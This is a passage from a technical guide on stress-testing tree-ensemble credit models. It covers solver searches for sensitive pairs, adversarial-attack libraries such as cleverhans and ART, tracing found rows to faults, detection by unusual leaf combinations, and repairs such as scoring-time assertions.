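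SViM also handles models with more than two classes. On these models, it finished all 538 searches and was about 15 times as fast as the 2016 encoding, which timed out on 256. A version of Veritas adapted to the same task finished only two.

### Pairs that resemble real data

A solver can return rows unlike anything in the data. On handwritten digits, one pair that Varshney and colleagues found was two meaningless blobs, which the model classified as a 3 and an 8. They tried two ways to get more realistic pairs.

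One method measures the share of real rows that fall in each interval of each feature, multiplies the shares, and looks for the pair with the highest product. This treats the features as independent. If 10% of customers are late and half pay 5,000 or more, a late customer who pays that much gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, even if the data contain no such customer.

The other method finds boxes, defined by ranges on up to three features, that contain no real rows, and excludes them from the solver's search. SViM uses both methods. The table gives the average distance from the pair's cell to the nearest real row, leaving out the features that differ within the pair.

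| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.57 |
| Empty boxes forbidden | 0.31 |
| Most common values preferred | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

Using both brought the pair closer to the data in about 86% of comparisons and moved it further away in 12%.

Forbidding empty boxes can exclude the rare rows that expose a fault like the one in Hall's model, which is the same risk a tester takes with mined rules. Preferring common values is safer because it only ranks the possible pairs, so the search would still find a pair in an empty region if it were the only one.

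### Counting the affected cells

Finding one sensitive pair doesn't show how many others exist. XCount, which Naik and colleagues released in May 2026, estimates how many cells belong to such pairs. A cell counts if another cell differs from it only in the chosen features, by at most d split points, and their log-odds differ by more than G.

In the two-tree model with d = 1 and G = 2, all four cells count for lateness, which moves the log-odds by 2.5, and none count for payment, which moves them by 0.9.

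XCount treats each pair of nearby intervals for the chosen features as a separate problem. Each pair fixes the outcome of some tests in the trees, so XCount can prune the branches those outcomes rule out. It then builds a decision diagram, a compact graph of how the score difference depends on the remaining split points, and keeps the paths on which the difference exceeds G. The same cell can appear in several of these problems, so XCount estimates the number of distinct cells from random samples. With the settings used in the experiments, the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true number.

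Naik and colleagues tested it on 3,194 instances from ten datasets. The ensembles had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, and each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

| Method | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 |
| Ganak, an exact counter | 721 |
| ApproxMC, an approximate counter | 579 |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 |

XCount solved more than twice as many instances as the next best method, but fewer than half of them all. Its success rate fell below 50% for ensembles with more than 400 split points, so it can't yet handle many of the models on which SViM can find a pair.

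Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. However, XCount would measure the share of cells that are sensitive, which can differ greatly from the share of customers in those cells. In the two-tree model, late customers occupy half the cells even if only 10% of customers are late, and in a larger model most cells contain no customers.

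The count of sensitive cells is more useful for comparing similar models. Naik and colleagues trained models on census data with increasingly strong penalties on large leaf values, then counted the sensitive cells in each model, using the same split points for all of them. The count tended to fall as the penalty rose, while accuracy stayed at about 86%.

### Why some searches never finish

Even deciding whether a tree ensemble can return a positive score is NP-complete, as is the search for glitches. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into trees. Suppose the puzzle has 13 conditions, each of the form "x or not y or z". Each condition becomes a tree that returns 1 if the condition holds and −13 if it fails. If any condition fails, the sum is at most 12 − 13 = −1, so the score is positive only if all 13 hold. Any method that could quickly search every tree ensemble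 could therefore also quickly solve every such puzzle.

Finding sensitive pairs is hard even when each tree has only one test. Varshney and colleagues show this using the problem of choosing numbers that add up to a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11, one tree per number returns either that number or 0, and a last tree returns −11.5 or −10.5 depending on feature s. Changing s flips the class only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly 11. For example, choosing 3 and 8 gives scores of −0.5 and +0.5. Finding the highest score of the same ensemble is easy, because each feature can take its best value independently of the others.

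The number of trees does not predict the running time well. SensPB took an average of 16 seconds per feature on a 200-tree model trained on random data, but 331 seconds on the IJCNN model, which has only 60 trees, though they are deeper. Kantchelian and colleagues found the nearest evading rows for an ordinary digit model with 1,000 trees. On another 1,000-tree model, trained to resist evasion, their solver had not finished after a day.

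A search that times out without finding an evading row doesn't prove that none exists. If the solver reports a lower bound on the distance to the nearest evading row, though, the tester can rule out any closer ones. With a bound of 0.3, for instance, no row less than 0.3 away evades the classifier.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof holds only for the threshold used in the search. In the altered two-tree model, late customers who pay 40,000 have log-odds of −0.1, or a probability of 0.475. They pass at a threshold of 0.5, but a lender with a threshold of 0.4 would still refuse them. The altered model also gives the same score to a late customer who has paid 5,000 and still owes 200,000, and that customer's score may now be too low.

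Mistakes in the feasibility rules can make a proof meaningless. If a tester requires a payment of at least 40,000 but accidentally caps payments at 30,000, the solver will correctly report that no row meets the conditions, whatever the model does. To catch this, the tester should first run the solver without the score condition and check that it finds a row. The rules should also accept the records of real customers.

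The encoding also assumes that every feature has a value. In XGBoost, a row with a missing value follows the default branches and may take a path that no number could produce. To cover missing values, the tester needs an extra variable for each feature that can be missing, with rules that send the row down those branches. Without these variables and rules, a solver could prove that no late customer gets a low score, even though a customer whose repayment status is missing does get one.

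## Choosing software: cleverhans and its alternatives

Hall searched his credit model with a few nested loops, and many testers need nothing more. Libraries help when a method is hard to program correctly, but most were designed for image networks. A tester working with tabular data has to check which models a library supports, what access to the model it requires, and whether it keeps the altered rows feasible.

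### What cleverhans is for

cleverhans is a free Python library of adversarial attacks. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to September 2016. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot maintained it at first, and a lab at the University of Toronto later took over. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reading cues from the people around it.

If a model keeps 90% accuracy under attack, either the model is robust or the attack is badly programmed. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues offer shared attack implementations so that researchers can compare results. They ask users to report the library version, the attack and its settings. If a bug fix changes benchmark results, the next release gets a new major version number, so results from versions 2 and 3 may not be comparable.

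The technical report also goes too far in saying that high accuracy against cleverhans assures researchers that a model is robust. A correctly programmed attack can still be unsuited to the model. For example, CAPGD failed on every row of the botnet data before MoEvA2 succeeded.

### Attacks, frameworks and releases

CleverHans 2.1.0, from 2018, had 11 attacks, of which only SPSA worked without gradients. The *attacks module* documentation for the older TensorFlow 1 code also includes HopSkipJump.

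| Attack | Approach | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | One step along the gradient | Gradients |
| Basic iterative method, PGD, momentum method | Many small steps | Gradients |
| L-BFGS | Looks for the smallest change that gives a chosen class | Gradients |
| Carlini-Wagner, elastic net | Balance the size of the change against the misclassification | Gradients |
| Saliency map | Changes the most influential features until the class flips | Gradients |
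| DeepFool | Steps towards the nearest boundary, treating it as flat | Gradients |
| Feature adversaries | Imitate another input's values inside the network | Gradients |
| SPSA | Estimates slopes from small random steps | Scores |
| HopSkipJump | Follows the decision boundary | Predicted class |

The latest cleverhans release is version 4.0.0, which Snyk's *cleverhans* page dates to 24 July 2021. It accepts models in JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2. According to the CleverHans release note, it no longer supports TensorFlow 1, although the old code remains in a separate folder.

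Each framework has its own set of attacks. Together, the version 4 tutorials cover all three frameworks, using the fast gradient method and PGD. The web page *CleverHans*, written five days after the release, suggests that some of version 3.1.0 had not yet been carried over. A tester who wants to use HopSkipJump or SPSA should first check that the folder for their framework contains it.

Development of cleverhans has largely stopped. The code last changed in April 2024, and an automated check in August 2025 gave the project a maintenance score of zero. The developers list Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7 in their test setup. The same check matched the repository to 447 known vulnerabilities, probably because its setup files allow very old versions of TensorFlow. Snyk lists no vulnerabilities in the cleverhans package itself, but a bank should still install it in an isolated environment.

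The default settings suit images better than tables. In the TensorFlow 1 code, HopSkipJump and Carlini-Wagner restrict every input to between 0 and 1. If a tester enters payments in New Taiwan dollars, customer 18421's payment of NT$1,326 becomes NT$1. Scaling the features to that range first avoids this, but the fast gradient method's default step of 0.3 is then far too large for some features. On Hall's card data, it would change the September payment by about NT$262,000 and the repayment status by three months.

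### Using cleverhans on a credit model made of trees

Hall's model is an XGBoost ensemble, so cleverhans's gradient attacks can't run on it directly. PyTorch can't differentiate through XGBoost's predictions, and the true gradient would be zero almost everywhere. It would be much safer for a tester's wrapper code to raise an error than to return that zero, because the fast gradient method would then leave every row unchanged and the model would appear perfectly robust.

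One workaround is to attack a differentiable surrogate. An older CleverHans tutorial trains a substitute network on the labels that a hidden model assigns to chosen inputs, then uses the substitute's gradients to find adversarial examples that also fool the hidden model. For Hall's model, the chosen inputs should include late customers who pay more than their limit, because a substitute trained only on ordinary customers would have no examples of how the trees score such rows.

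Another option is to smooth the trees themselves. In the two-tree model, tree B's jump at 5,000 can be replaced with

0.3 − 0.9 · σ((p − 5,000) / w),

where p is the payment, σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and w sets the width of the transition. With w = 1,000, the curve is close to the real tree, but its slope at a payment of 20,000 is practically zero, so the search still has nothing to follow. With w = 10,000 there is a usable slope, but the smoothed tree returns −0.44 at 20,000 instead of −0.6. It also implies that paying more would keep lowering the risk, when the real score has been flat since 5,000. The smoothing therefore hides the very fault the tester is looking for.

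The tester has to score any row found on a surrogate again on the real trees. If the attack fails there, the tester learns little, because the surrogate may have been a poor imitation.

The alternative is an attack that needs only the model's outputs. HopSkipJump works on trees, but it needs many queries, produces fractional values and can't prove that no adversarial example exists. SPSA, like ZOO, estimates slopes from small steps, so it will probably also stall when both steps land in the same cell.

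These methods search for inputs that change the model's decision, so none of them tests directly for the over-limit fault, in which the decision stays the same when a late customer pays everything. A tester needs a query or solver program that checks for that condition.

### The same attack in different libraries

A well-known library can still have a weak version of an attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. The implementations came from cleverhans, Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), three other libraries and researchers' original code. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scored 100% if, for every image, it matched the smallest successful change that any attack had found.

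On small colour photographs, the original APGD attack scored 90.9% on one distance measure, while ART's version scored 26%. ART restarted the search five times by default and the original only once, so ART's version used up its allowance before it could try smaller changes. With a larger allowance or a single restart, it might have done much better.

The inventors' own code wasn't always the best version either. On a larger image dataset, with another distance measure, the original APGD scored 36.2%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9%. The two used different loss functions by default. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors, including one that made a Foolbox attack crash.

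cleverhans appeared among the worst performers only for its fast gradient method. Other libraries' versions did about equally badly, so the weakness was in the attack itself. The follow-up paper *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) advises practitioners to audit implementations before relying on them.

A tester can check the software by running it on a model with a known answer. For the two-feature logistic regression used earlier to illustrate gradients, a fast gradient step of 0.05 should lower the customer's probability of default from 0.55 to 0.48. If the result is different, the tester should check the scaling, the loss and the direction of the step.

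### How the alternatives compare

ART, which IBM researchers released in 2018, accepts far more kinds of model than cleverhans. OECD's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* lists XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn among the supported libraries. ART includes query-only attacks such as HopSkipJump and ZOO, which can run on trees. It accepts tabular data, but the tester still has to add most of the rules that keep rows feasible.

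As of June 2026, ART's newest release was still version 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The code last changed in December 2025, according to OpenTrain. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* reports that in versions up to 1.20.1, ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines, can execute hostile code hidden in a model file. Testers who use that component should load only trusted files.

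Foolbox accepts PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX models. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber et al., 2020) describes version 3, a rewrite that runs natively in all three frameworks from one code base. For a network in one of these frameworks, Foolbox is a useful second implementation to compare with ART's, but like cleverhans it has no general way to enforce a table's rules.

TabularBench and AURORA were designed for tables. TabularBench includes rules that relate columns, but only for its own datasets, so a lender has to write rules for its own data. AURORA repairs rows only after the attack has finished. Silva and colleagues suggest enforcing validity at each step instead, and leave links between features to future work. AURORA includes the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Silva and colleagues omitted from their CatBoost test because it needs gradients.

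The remaining tools in the table are research software for tree ensembles. Veritas searches for extreme scores, Vikriti runs Chandra and colleagues' glitch search, and XCount counts sensitive cells.

| Software | Models | Access needed | Categories | Linked columns | Latest release or research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleverhans | JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 networks | Mostly gradients | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Release in July 2021, code change in April 2024 |
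| ART | Networks and most tree libraries | Gradients or outputs | Mostly left to the tester | Left to the tester | Release in July 2025, code change in December 2025 |
| Foolbox | PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX networks | Gradients or outputs | Left to the tester | Left to the tester | Version 3 paper in 2020 |
| TabularBench | Tabular networks | Gradients and scores for CAA | Written rules | Written rules | New tests on its networks in 2025 |
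| AURORA | Any model for its query-only attacks | Outputs, plus gradients for Carlini-Wagner | Repairs one-hot columns | Only combinations of categories, through A2PM | Paper in 2026 |
| Veritas | Tree ensembles | All trees | Rules on features | Some rules | Comparison tests in 2026 |
| Vikriti | Tree ensembles | All trees | No general check | No general check | Paper in 2025 |
| XCount | Tree ensembles | All trees | No feasibility check | No feasibility check | Released in May 2026 |

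Research software may go unmaintained even if its paper is recent, so a bank that relies on it should keep a copy of the version it tested and be ready to maintain that copy itself.

### A bank's XGBoost model with full access

The bank should start with its own sweeps and small grids, which need no special library and can run on the exact model in production.

The best next step for the over-limit question is to use a solver such as Gurobi on the mixed-integer program described earlier. Veritas is a good alternative when the rules are simpler, especially if the bank wants a usable upper limit on the score before the search finishes. Solvers allow small rounding errors, so the bank should use the real model to score every row a solver returns.

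Vikriti is worth running if some features have no monotonicity constraint, unlike in Hall's model, where every feature has one. SViM, the 2026 search for sensitive pairs, is a better first choice than XCount for checking whether a feature such as sex has too much influence, because it returns actual rows and handles larger ensembles. XCount can then be used to compare versions of a small model after retraining.

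If the exact search times out, MoEvA2 can look for examples under the same written rules. cleverhans adds little here because any gradient attack would need a surrogate model, and the bank can already inspect the original model's trees.

### A neural network

CAA, the attack used in TabularBench, is the most suitable starting point for a tabular network. The lender has to supply its own rules and choose a distance limit large enough to allow the changes it wants to test. If categories matter, CaFA's gradient search can switch them directly.

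ART or Foolbox can then provide a second implementation of PGD. If the two implementations give very different results with the same limits, the tester should compare their losses, restarts and step sizes before drawing conclusions about the network. cleverhans is still useful for reproducing an older result if the tester uses the same major version and settings.

### A vendor's model behind an interface

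Without the model file, the tester can't use an exact search or calculate gradients. If the interface returns a score, sweeps and PermuteAttack are good first choices, followed by MoEvA2 if the table has many rules. If it returns only a class, the tester can run HopSkipJump through ART, or through AURORA, which repairs the categories.

The number of queries often determines whether an attack is practical. In the older cleverhans code, HopSkipJump runs for 64 rounds by default, using 100 queries to estimate a direction in the first round and more in later rounds, so each starting row needs at least 6,400 queries. At a tenth of a second per query, one row takes more than ten minutes and 1,000 rows take over a week.

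A2PM may be a faster method to try first. In Silva and colleagues' test on 1,000 rows, it took 0.17 seconds, compared with 196 seconds for HopSkipJump and 422 for Boundary Attack. Querying the classifier through a remote interface would change those times.

When queries are expensive, the tester can train a tree ensemble to imitate the vendor's model and search that instead. An exact search can find promising rows without querying the vendor's model, and the tester only has to send those rows to the vendor. But the vendor's model may still have adversarial examples even if the search proves that the imitation has none.

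## Tracing a found row to the fault in the model

A search can return thousands of rows that all expose the same fault. Hall's three highest-scoring rows describe different delays but share a score of 0.60917, and his three lowest-scoring rows share 0.026825. Before repairing a model, the tester has to work out how many separate faults the rows expose, what causes each fault and how many customers it affects.

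The two-tree credit model is small enough to trace by hand. Tree A returns +1.5 for late customers and −1.0 for the rest, and tree B returns −0.6 for payments of 5,000 or more and +0.3 for smaller ones. The starting row describes a 30-year-old customer who is two months late, owes 40,000, has a limit of 50,000 and has paid 2,000. The lender's rule forbids the model from predicting default when the latest payment clears the whole debt. The search raised the payment to 40,000, the age to 52 and the limit to 80,000, and the model still predicts default with a probability of 0.71.

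### Confirming the score

The tester first sends the raw record through the production system, because the score there may differ from the one in the search. Hall's training run built 151 trees, but the test AUC peaked at the 101st, so his code limits XGBoost to the first 101 at every prediction. A production system without that limit would add up all 151 and return different scores.

### Undoing unnecessary changes

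The tester then restores the original values one at a time and checks whether the row still breaks the rule:

1. With the age back at 30, the log-odds stay at 0.9 and the row still breaks the rule. The age stays at 30.
2. With the limit back at 50,000, again nothing changes. The limit stays at 50,000.
3. With the payment back at 2,000, the model still predicts default, but the customer hasn't cleared the debt, so the rule no longer applies. The tester returns the payment to 40,000.

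Only the change in payment matters. A tester who checked the prediction instead of the rule would have undone all three changes and returned to the starting row.

Linked columns, such as a loan and its instalment, have to be restored to their original values together. The order in which columns are restored can also affect which one appears to be the cause. Suppose the search made a customer late in both July and September, and either delay is enough to cause the error. If the tester restores July first, the error remains until September is restored too, so September appears to be the only cause. Restoring September first shows that July is also a cause.

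### Grouping rows by their leaves

Rows that reach the same leaf in every tree get the same score for the same reason, so the tester can group them and examine one row from each group. XGBoost can report which leaf a row reaches in each tree. In the two-tree model, every late customer who pays 5,000 or more reaches the leaves +1.5 and −0.6. A thousand found rows for such customers would form a single group, even if their delays and payments differed.

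Hall's grid contains a lot of this repetition. Five of its ten values for the September repayment status, those from 3.85 months up, have the same average score to six decimal places. The monotonicity constraint prevents any customer's score from falling as the delay grows, so a constant average implies that hardly any score rises either. The 5,000 rows with those statuses therefore probably contain no more than about 1,000 different scores.

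Exact matching of leaf combinations is too strict for large ensembles. Devos, Perini and colleagues, in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, counted the possible combinations in small XGBoost models of Californian house prices. The data have eight features and about 20,600 rows. A model with six trees had 62,248 combinations, and one with eight trees had 385,214. In a model with 100 trees, two rows with the same fault will often differ in a few leaves irrelevant to the fault.

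The tester can instead group rows that differ in only a few trees, or rows that needed the same features changed. Grouping by features should give a manageable number of groups, because Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that adversarial examples for tree ensembles tend to change a consistent and fairly small set of features.

### Comparing the starting row with the altered row

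The next step is to compare the two rows' decision paths and Shapley values. The Shapley values below assume, as before, that 10% of customers are late and half pay 5,000 or more.

| | Starting row, paid 2,000 | Altered row, paid 40,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf in tree A | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Leaf in tree B | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Log-odds of default | +1.8 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Probability of default | 0.86 | 0.71 | −0.15 |
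| Shapley value of lateness | +2.25 | +2.25 | 0 |
| Shapley value of payment | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.9 |

Tree A's +1.5 leaf decides the outcome because tree B's lowest leaf is too small to offset it. But both rows reach the +1.5 leaf, so it cancels out of the last column, which shows only that the payment lowered the score as it should. The differences between two rows show where a jump comes from when the score moves too far, but when it moves too little, the tester has to look at the leaves the rows share.

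In a large ensemble, the tester needs a way to sum up the differences across many trees. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, takes each tree in which two rows reach different leaves and assigns the difference to the feature tested where their paths split. One example compares two applicants for a home equity line of credit. The model gave one a 0.151 probability of approval and the other 0.733, a gap of 2.734 in log-odds. Of this gap, 2.260 came from 75 trees in which the paths split on the share of revolving credit in use, which was 81% for one applicant and 0% for the other.

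These contributions add up exactly to the gap, but they don't predict the effect of changing one feature. Adding one feature's contribution of 2.260 to the rejected applicant's log-odds would raise the probability of approval to 0.63, above the threshold of 0.5. When Luzio changed only that feature, the log-odds rose by 1.110, which gives a probability of 0.35. The rise was smaller because later splits in the same trees test other features, on which the two applicants still differ. The tester therefore has to score the row again after each change, as in the undoing step.

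### Counting training rows and real customers

Suppose the two-tree model was trained on data from 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 were late and 5,000 paid 5,000 or more. Both leaves that the found row reaches are then based on plenty of data. But if only 20 late customers paid that much, the data provide little evidence about the combination. If none of those 20 cleared their debt, the data contain no examples of the case in the lender's rule.

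In a large ensemble, the found row's exact cell will usually contain no training rows, so it's more useful to count the training rows that meet the conditions left after the undoing step. In this case, those are customers at least two months late whose payment covers their debt.

The tester then runs the same conditions on recent production records to see how many real customers the fault affects. Finding none in a random sample of 30,000 doesn't prove that the fault is harmless, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a lender with two million customers might have 200 affected customers.

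### The usual causes and their signs

**Too few training rows.** The sign is the pattern just described, where each leaf has plenty of rows but the combination has few. The tester can also retrain the model on several random samples of the data. Scores will probably vary more between samples in sparse regions than in well-covered ones.

If the fault is in the default branch for missing values, a blank field reaches the same leaf in every tree as some extreme value of that feature. For example, the card model scored a missing repayment status the same as the best status. Replacing the blank with an ordinary value makes the error disappear.

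If a coding or unit error occurs before the model, the production score differs from the score the model gives when the tester enters the correct values directly. For example, if a payment feed switches to thousands, a payment of 40,000 reaches the two-tree model as 40, and the late customer's probability of default is 0.86 instead of 0.71. Undocumented codes are another sign of such an error. The card data's description lists education codes from 1 to 4, but the column runs from 0 to 6. Hall's constraint on education prevents the unexplained code 6 from scoring as less risky than code 1, a graduate degree.

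**One feature dominates the score.** It decides the outcome in group after group, and no values of the other features can offset it, as with lateness in the two-tree model.

A dominant feature may deserve its weight, and Hall's main test of whether it does is weak. He changed every customer's September status from 0 to two months late, and the average error for customers who had repaid rose from 0.173 to 0.809. He took this as a sign that the model relies too heavily on the status. But he kept the original outcomes, and most customers who repaid had not been two months late, so any model that uses the status sensibly would also do badly. A better test would compare the scores of customers who really were two months late with their default rate, which was about 70%.

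A correct boundary can be mistaken for a fault. In that case, nearby training rows support the change in prediction. Chandra and colleagues treat a change as expected if the training rows within the search distance include both classes, and as unexpected if they all belong to one class. If there are too few nearby rows to compare, they leave the case undecided.

That rule is too lenient for credit. Customers with the same record often have different outcomes, so almost any well-populated neighbourhood contains both classes. A tester should instead compare default rates on the two sides of the split. In the card data, the default rate more than doubles between one and two months late, which supports a large jump in the score.

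A subject expert can help with unclear cases. Three oncologists independently agreed that the breast cancer glitch was an anomaly. But its rows included a negative standard error, which is impossible, so the tester should check that a row is feasible before asking an expert about it.

### Constraints set in the wrong direction

If a constraint is set in the wrong direction, the score stays flat where the real risk rises or falls. The tester can check for this by retraining the model without that one constraint. If the score then moves in the direction the constraint had forbidden, and the error on held-out customers falls, the constraint was probably wrong.

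The card model's constraints on bills are likely sources of the fault, because Hall took their directions from very weak correlations with default. The April bill's correlation is −0.0054. With 30,000 customers, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.017 to +0.006, so the data don't establish whether the correlation is positive or negative. The same is true of the May bill, whose correlation is −0.0068.

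The September bill's correlation, −0.0196, is too strong to be mere chance, but it may still give the wrong direction. The constraint governs what happens when the bill rises while the credit limit stays the same, whereas the correlation compares customers with different limits. Customers with larger limits default less often, with a correlation of −0.154, and they probably also run up larger bills. Once the limit is held fixed, the correlation between bill and default has the same sign as

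−0.0196 + 0.154 · r,

where r is the correlation between limit and bill. This is positive whenever r is above 0.13. In that case, among customers with the same limit, larger bills go with more defaults, and the constraint forbids the model to learn it. It would also explain why a customer who pays off her bill could see her score get worse.

### Detecting adversarial rows by unusual leaf combinations

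If faults tend to lie where the training data contain few similar combinations of leaves, the combination itself could reveal an adversarial row. Devos and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how far each row's combination is from those of the training rows:

distance(x) = the smallest number of trees in which x and a training row reach different leaves.

The comparison uses only correctly classified training rows from the class the model predicts for x. A large distance means that even the most similar of these rows took different paths from x in many trees.

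Devos and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets with three kinds of ensemble: XGBoost, random forests and GROOT, a forest trained to resist attacks. For each test, they generated 500 adversarial rows with each of four attacks and mixed these with 2,000 normal rows. They measured detection by AUC, which here is the probability that an adversarial row is rated more suspicious than a normal one. The leaf distance had an AUC between 0.90 and 1.00 on the XGBoost models, and at least 0.85 in every test.

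Two of the attacks look for the smallest change that flips the prediction, so their rows usually score close to the threshold. The other two produce confident errors. The table compares average results across the datasets for the leaf distance, a check for scores near 0.5, and two standard methods for finding unusual rows.

| Method | XGBoost, near the threshold | XGBoost, confident errors | Random forest, near the threshold | Random forest, confident errors |
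|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf distance | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Score close to 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The last two methods use only the feature values and did much worse than the leaf distance. This suggests that many adversarial rows look fairly ordinary as records but take an unusual set of paths through the trees. It also supports the idea that the model adds up leaf values fitted to different groups of customers, in combinations that were never tested in training. Devos and colleagues also prove that adversarial rows have larger leaf distances on average, but the proof assumes that these rows use unusual combinations, so the evidence for that assumption comes from the experiments.

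The method would miss the fault in the two-tree model. If some of the 20 late customers who paid 5,000 or more did default, the model classified those customers correctly. The found row shares both of their leaves, so its distance is zero. An unusual customer can also have an unusual combination and still get a reasonable score. A large distance suggests too few training rows, while a distance near zero is a reason to check first for a dominant feature or a bad constraint.

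Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani got much less consistent results with the leaf distance in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. They tested it on four datasets of network and vehicle traffic, with equal numbers of altered and unaltered records. Its accuracy was 97% and 98% on two of them but only 50% and 56% on the others. The size of the changes doesn't explain the difference, because the method did badly on the dataset with the largest changes, up to 0.5% of a feature's range, and well on one where they were at most 0.015%. Their own method, which checks whether a record lies in or near a region where small changes are known to flip the prediction, reached at least 98% on all four.

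False alarms are also a problem because real traffic contains far fewer adversarial rows than these tests do. Suppose one row in 1,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of normal rows. Out of 100,000 rows, it would flag 90 adversarial ones and 4,995 normal ones. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, acknowledge that a distance threshold may be hard to choose in practice. They also say the method may inspire new attacks, which could, for instance, search only among familiar leaf combinations.

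### Ranking faults by frequency and cost

Once the tester has separated the faults, a simple estimate can rank them:

annual cost = customers affected per year × average cost per customer.

The cost of a wrong approval is the expected loss. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* uses the standard formula, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the debt the lender would lose, and the amount owed. If these are 0.7, 0.6 and 40,000, the expected loss is 16,800. The probability should come from the default rate of similar real customers, because the tester has just found the model's own score to be wrong.

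Wrong refusals cost the lender the profit it would have made from those customers, minus the losses from any who would have defaulted. If enough of them would have defaulted, the refusals save money and the supposed fault may be a correct decision. This estimate doesn't include the applicants' own losses, so a lender should consider those separately.

The table shows the estimate applied to three faults, with invented numbers. The third fault is the glitch from the earlier example, in which an extra tree raises the risk for payments between 3,000 and 3,200.

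| Fault | Success rate of the search | Customers per year | Average cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses late customers who clear their debt | 95% | 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Approves late customers with a blank repayment status | 100% | 5 | 16,800 | 84,000 |
| Refuses punctual customers who pay 3,000 to 3,200 | 6% | 400 | 500 | 200,000 |

The fault with the lowest success rate costs the most. A success rate is the share of starting rows from which the search reaches an error, so it depends on how far and how long the search is allowed to run. The starting rows might all lead to the same cell, which might contain no real customers. The number of affected cells, which Naik and colleagues estimate, has a similar weakness because most cells in a large model are empty.

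Past frequency can understate how often a fault will occur if people can trigger it on purpose. Five late customers a year might leave the repayment status blank by accident, but many more could leave it blank if they learned that this gets them approved. If 100 did, the annual cost would rise from 84,000 to 1.68 million, and this fault would move to the top of the list. Past frequency is a better guide for the first fault, because late customers who clear their debt gain nothing from it.

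## Repairing the model and testing it again

The right repair depends on the cause of the fault, and the wrong repair can hide the fault or make it worse. For example, if a payment feed has switched to reporting amounts in thousands, retraining on that feed would only fit the model to the wrong unit.

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Too few training rows | Collect or reweight rows, or add a feature that groups similar cases |
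| Default branch for missing values | Refuse to score blanks, or train on them explicitly |
| Coding or unit error | Correct the data feed and leave the model alone |
| One dominant feature | Add a feature that captures what can offset it |
| Constraint in the wrong direction | Remove or reverse it and retrain |
| Correct boundary | None |

Stronger regularisation, which Hall suggested, wouldn't repair the two-tree credit model. Halving every leaf value lowers the late customer's probability of default from 0.71 to 0.61, so the model still predicts default. XGBoost's penalty λ also shrinks leaves more when they have fewer training rows, and the leaves it shrinks most may include those for large payments, which ought to offset lateness.

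### An assertion for payments above the limit

Retraining and approving a model takes time, so the quickest repair is often a scoring-time assertion. For the fault in Hall's model, the lender could write:

if payment > credit limit and score > threshold, send the case to a reviewer.

The rule compares the payment with the wrong amount for some customers. Customer 18421 had a limit of NT$40,000 but could have cleared her August bill with NT$20,018, and the rule would not have flagged that payment. A version that compares the payment with the previous bill would flag it. The lender should run both versions on past records to see how many cases each would send for review.

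Missing values need their own assertion. In many programming languages, a comparison with a missing value returns false, so a row with no recorded limit would go undetected.

Flagging takes the least work. The system logs the case and leaves the model's decision unchanged. Developers can use the log to see how often the fault occurs, but flagging doesn't help the customer.

Human review takes more staff time but can correct the decision. If 200 customers a year trigger the rule and each review takes half an hour, the lender needs 100 hours a year. The reviewer should see the payment and the remaining debt, not just the score. If the lender also records what these customers do later, it gradually collects the training rows that the model lacked.

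Overriding the score is fast, but the lender has to choose a replacement. The default rate of similar customers is a better choice than zero, though there may be too few of them to estimate it well. Zero would be wrong because these customers can still default, despite Hall's claim that they cannot. An override also creates a new jump in the score, because a customer who pays one dollar less than the required amount keeps the old score. An applicant who knew the rule could borrow elsewhere, pay the bill and run up the card again after approval.

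Human review is probably the best choice until the lender has enough outcomes to set a replacement score. The assertion should also cover every use of the score. If it applies only to approvals, a pricing system that uses the same score will still charge the customer for a 71% risk.

### New features, constraints, blanks and data

The trees in Hall's model could only approximate the comparison between payment and limit in steps. A single split is enough if the model has a new feature that divides the payment by the limit or by the previous bill. Suppose we add a third tree to the two-tree model, which returns −1.5 if the payment covers the previous bill and 0 otherwise. A late customer who owed 40,000 and paid it all now has log-odds of 1.5 − 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.6, or a probability of 0.35.

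The ratio also groups customers with different limits and debts, so the model can learn the ratio's effect from more rows. But most of those customers will be punctual, and the effect learned from them may be too small to offset a long delay. A customer with no previous bill has no ratio, so the developer has to assign a value. Otherwise the model would send the blank down its default branches.

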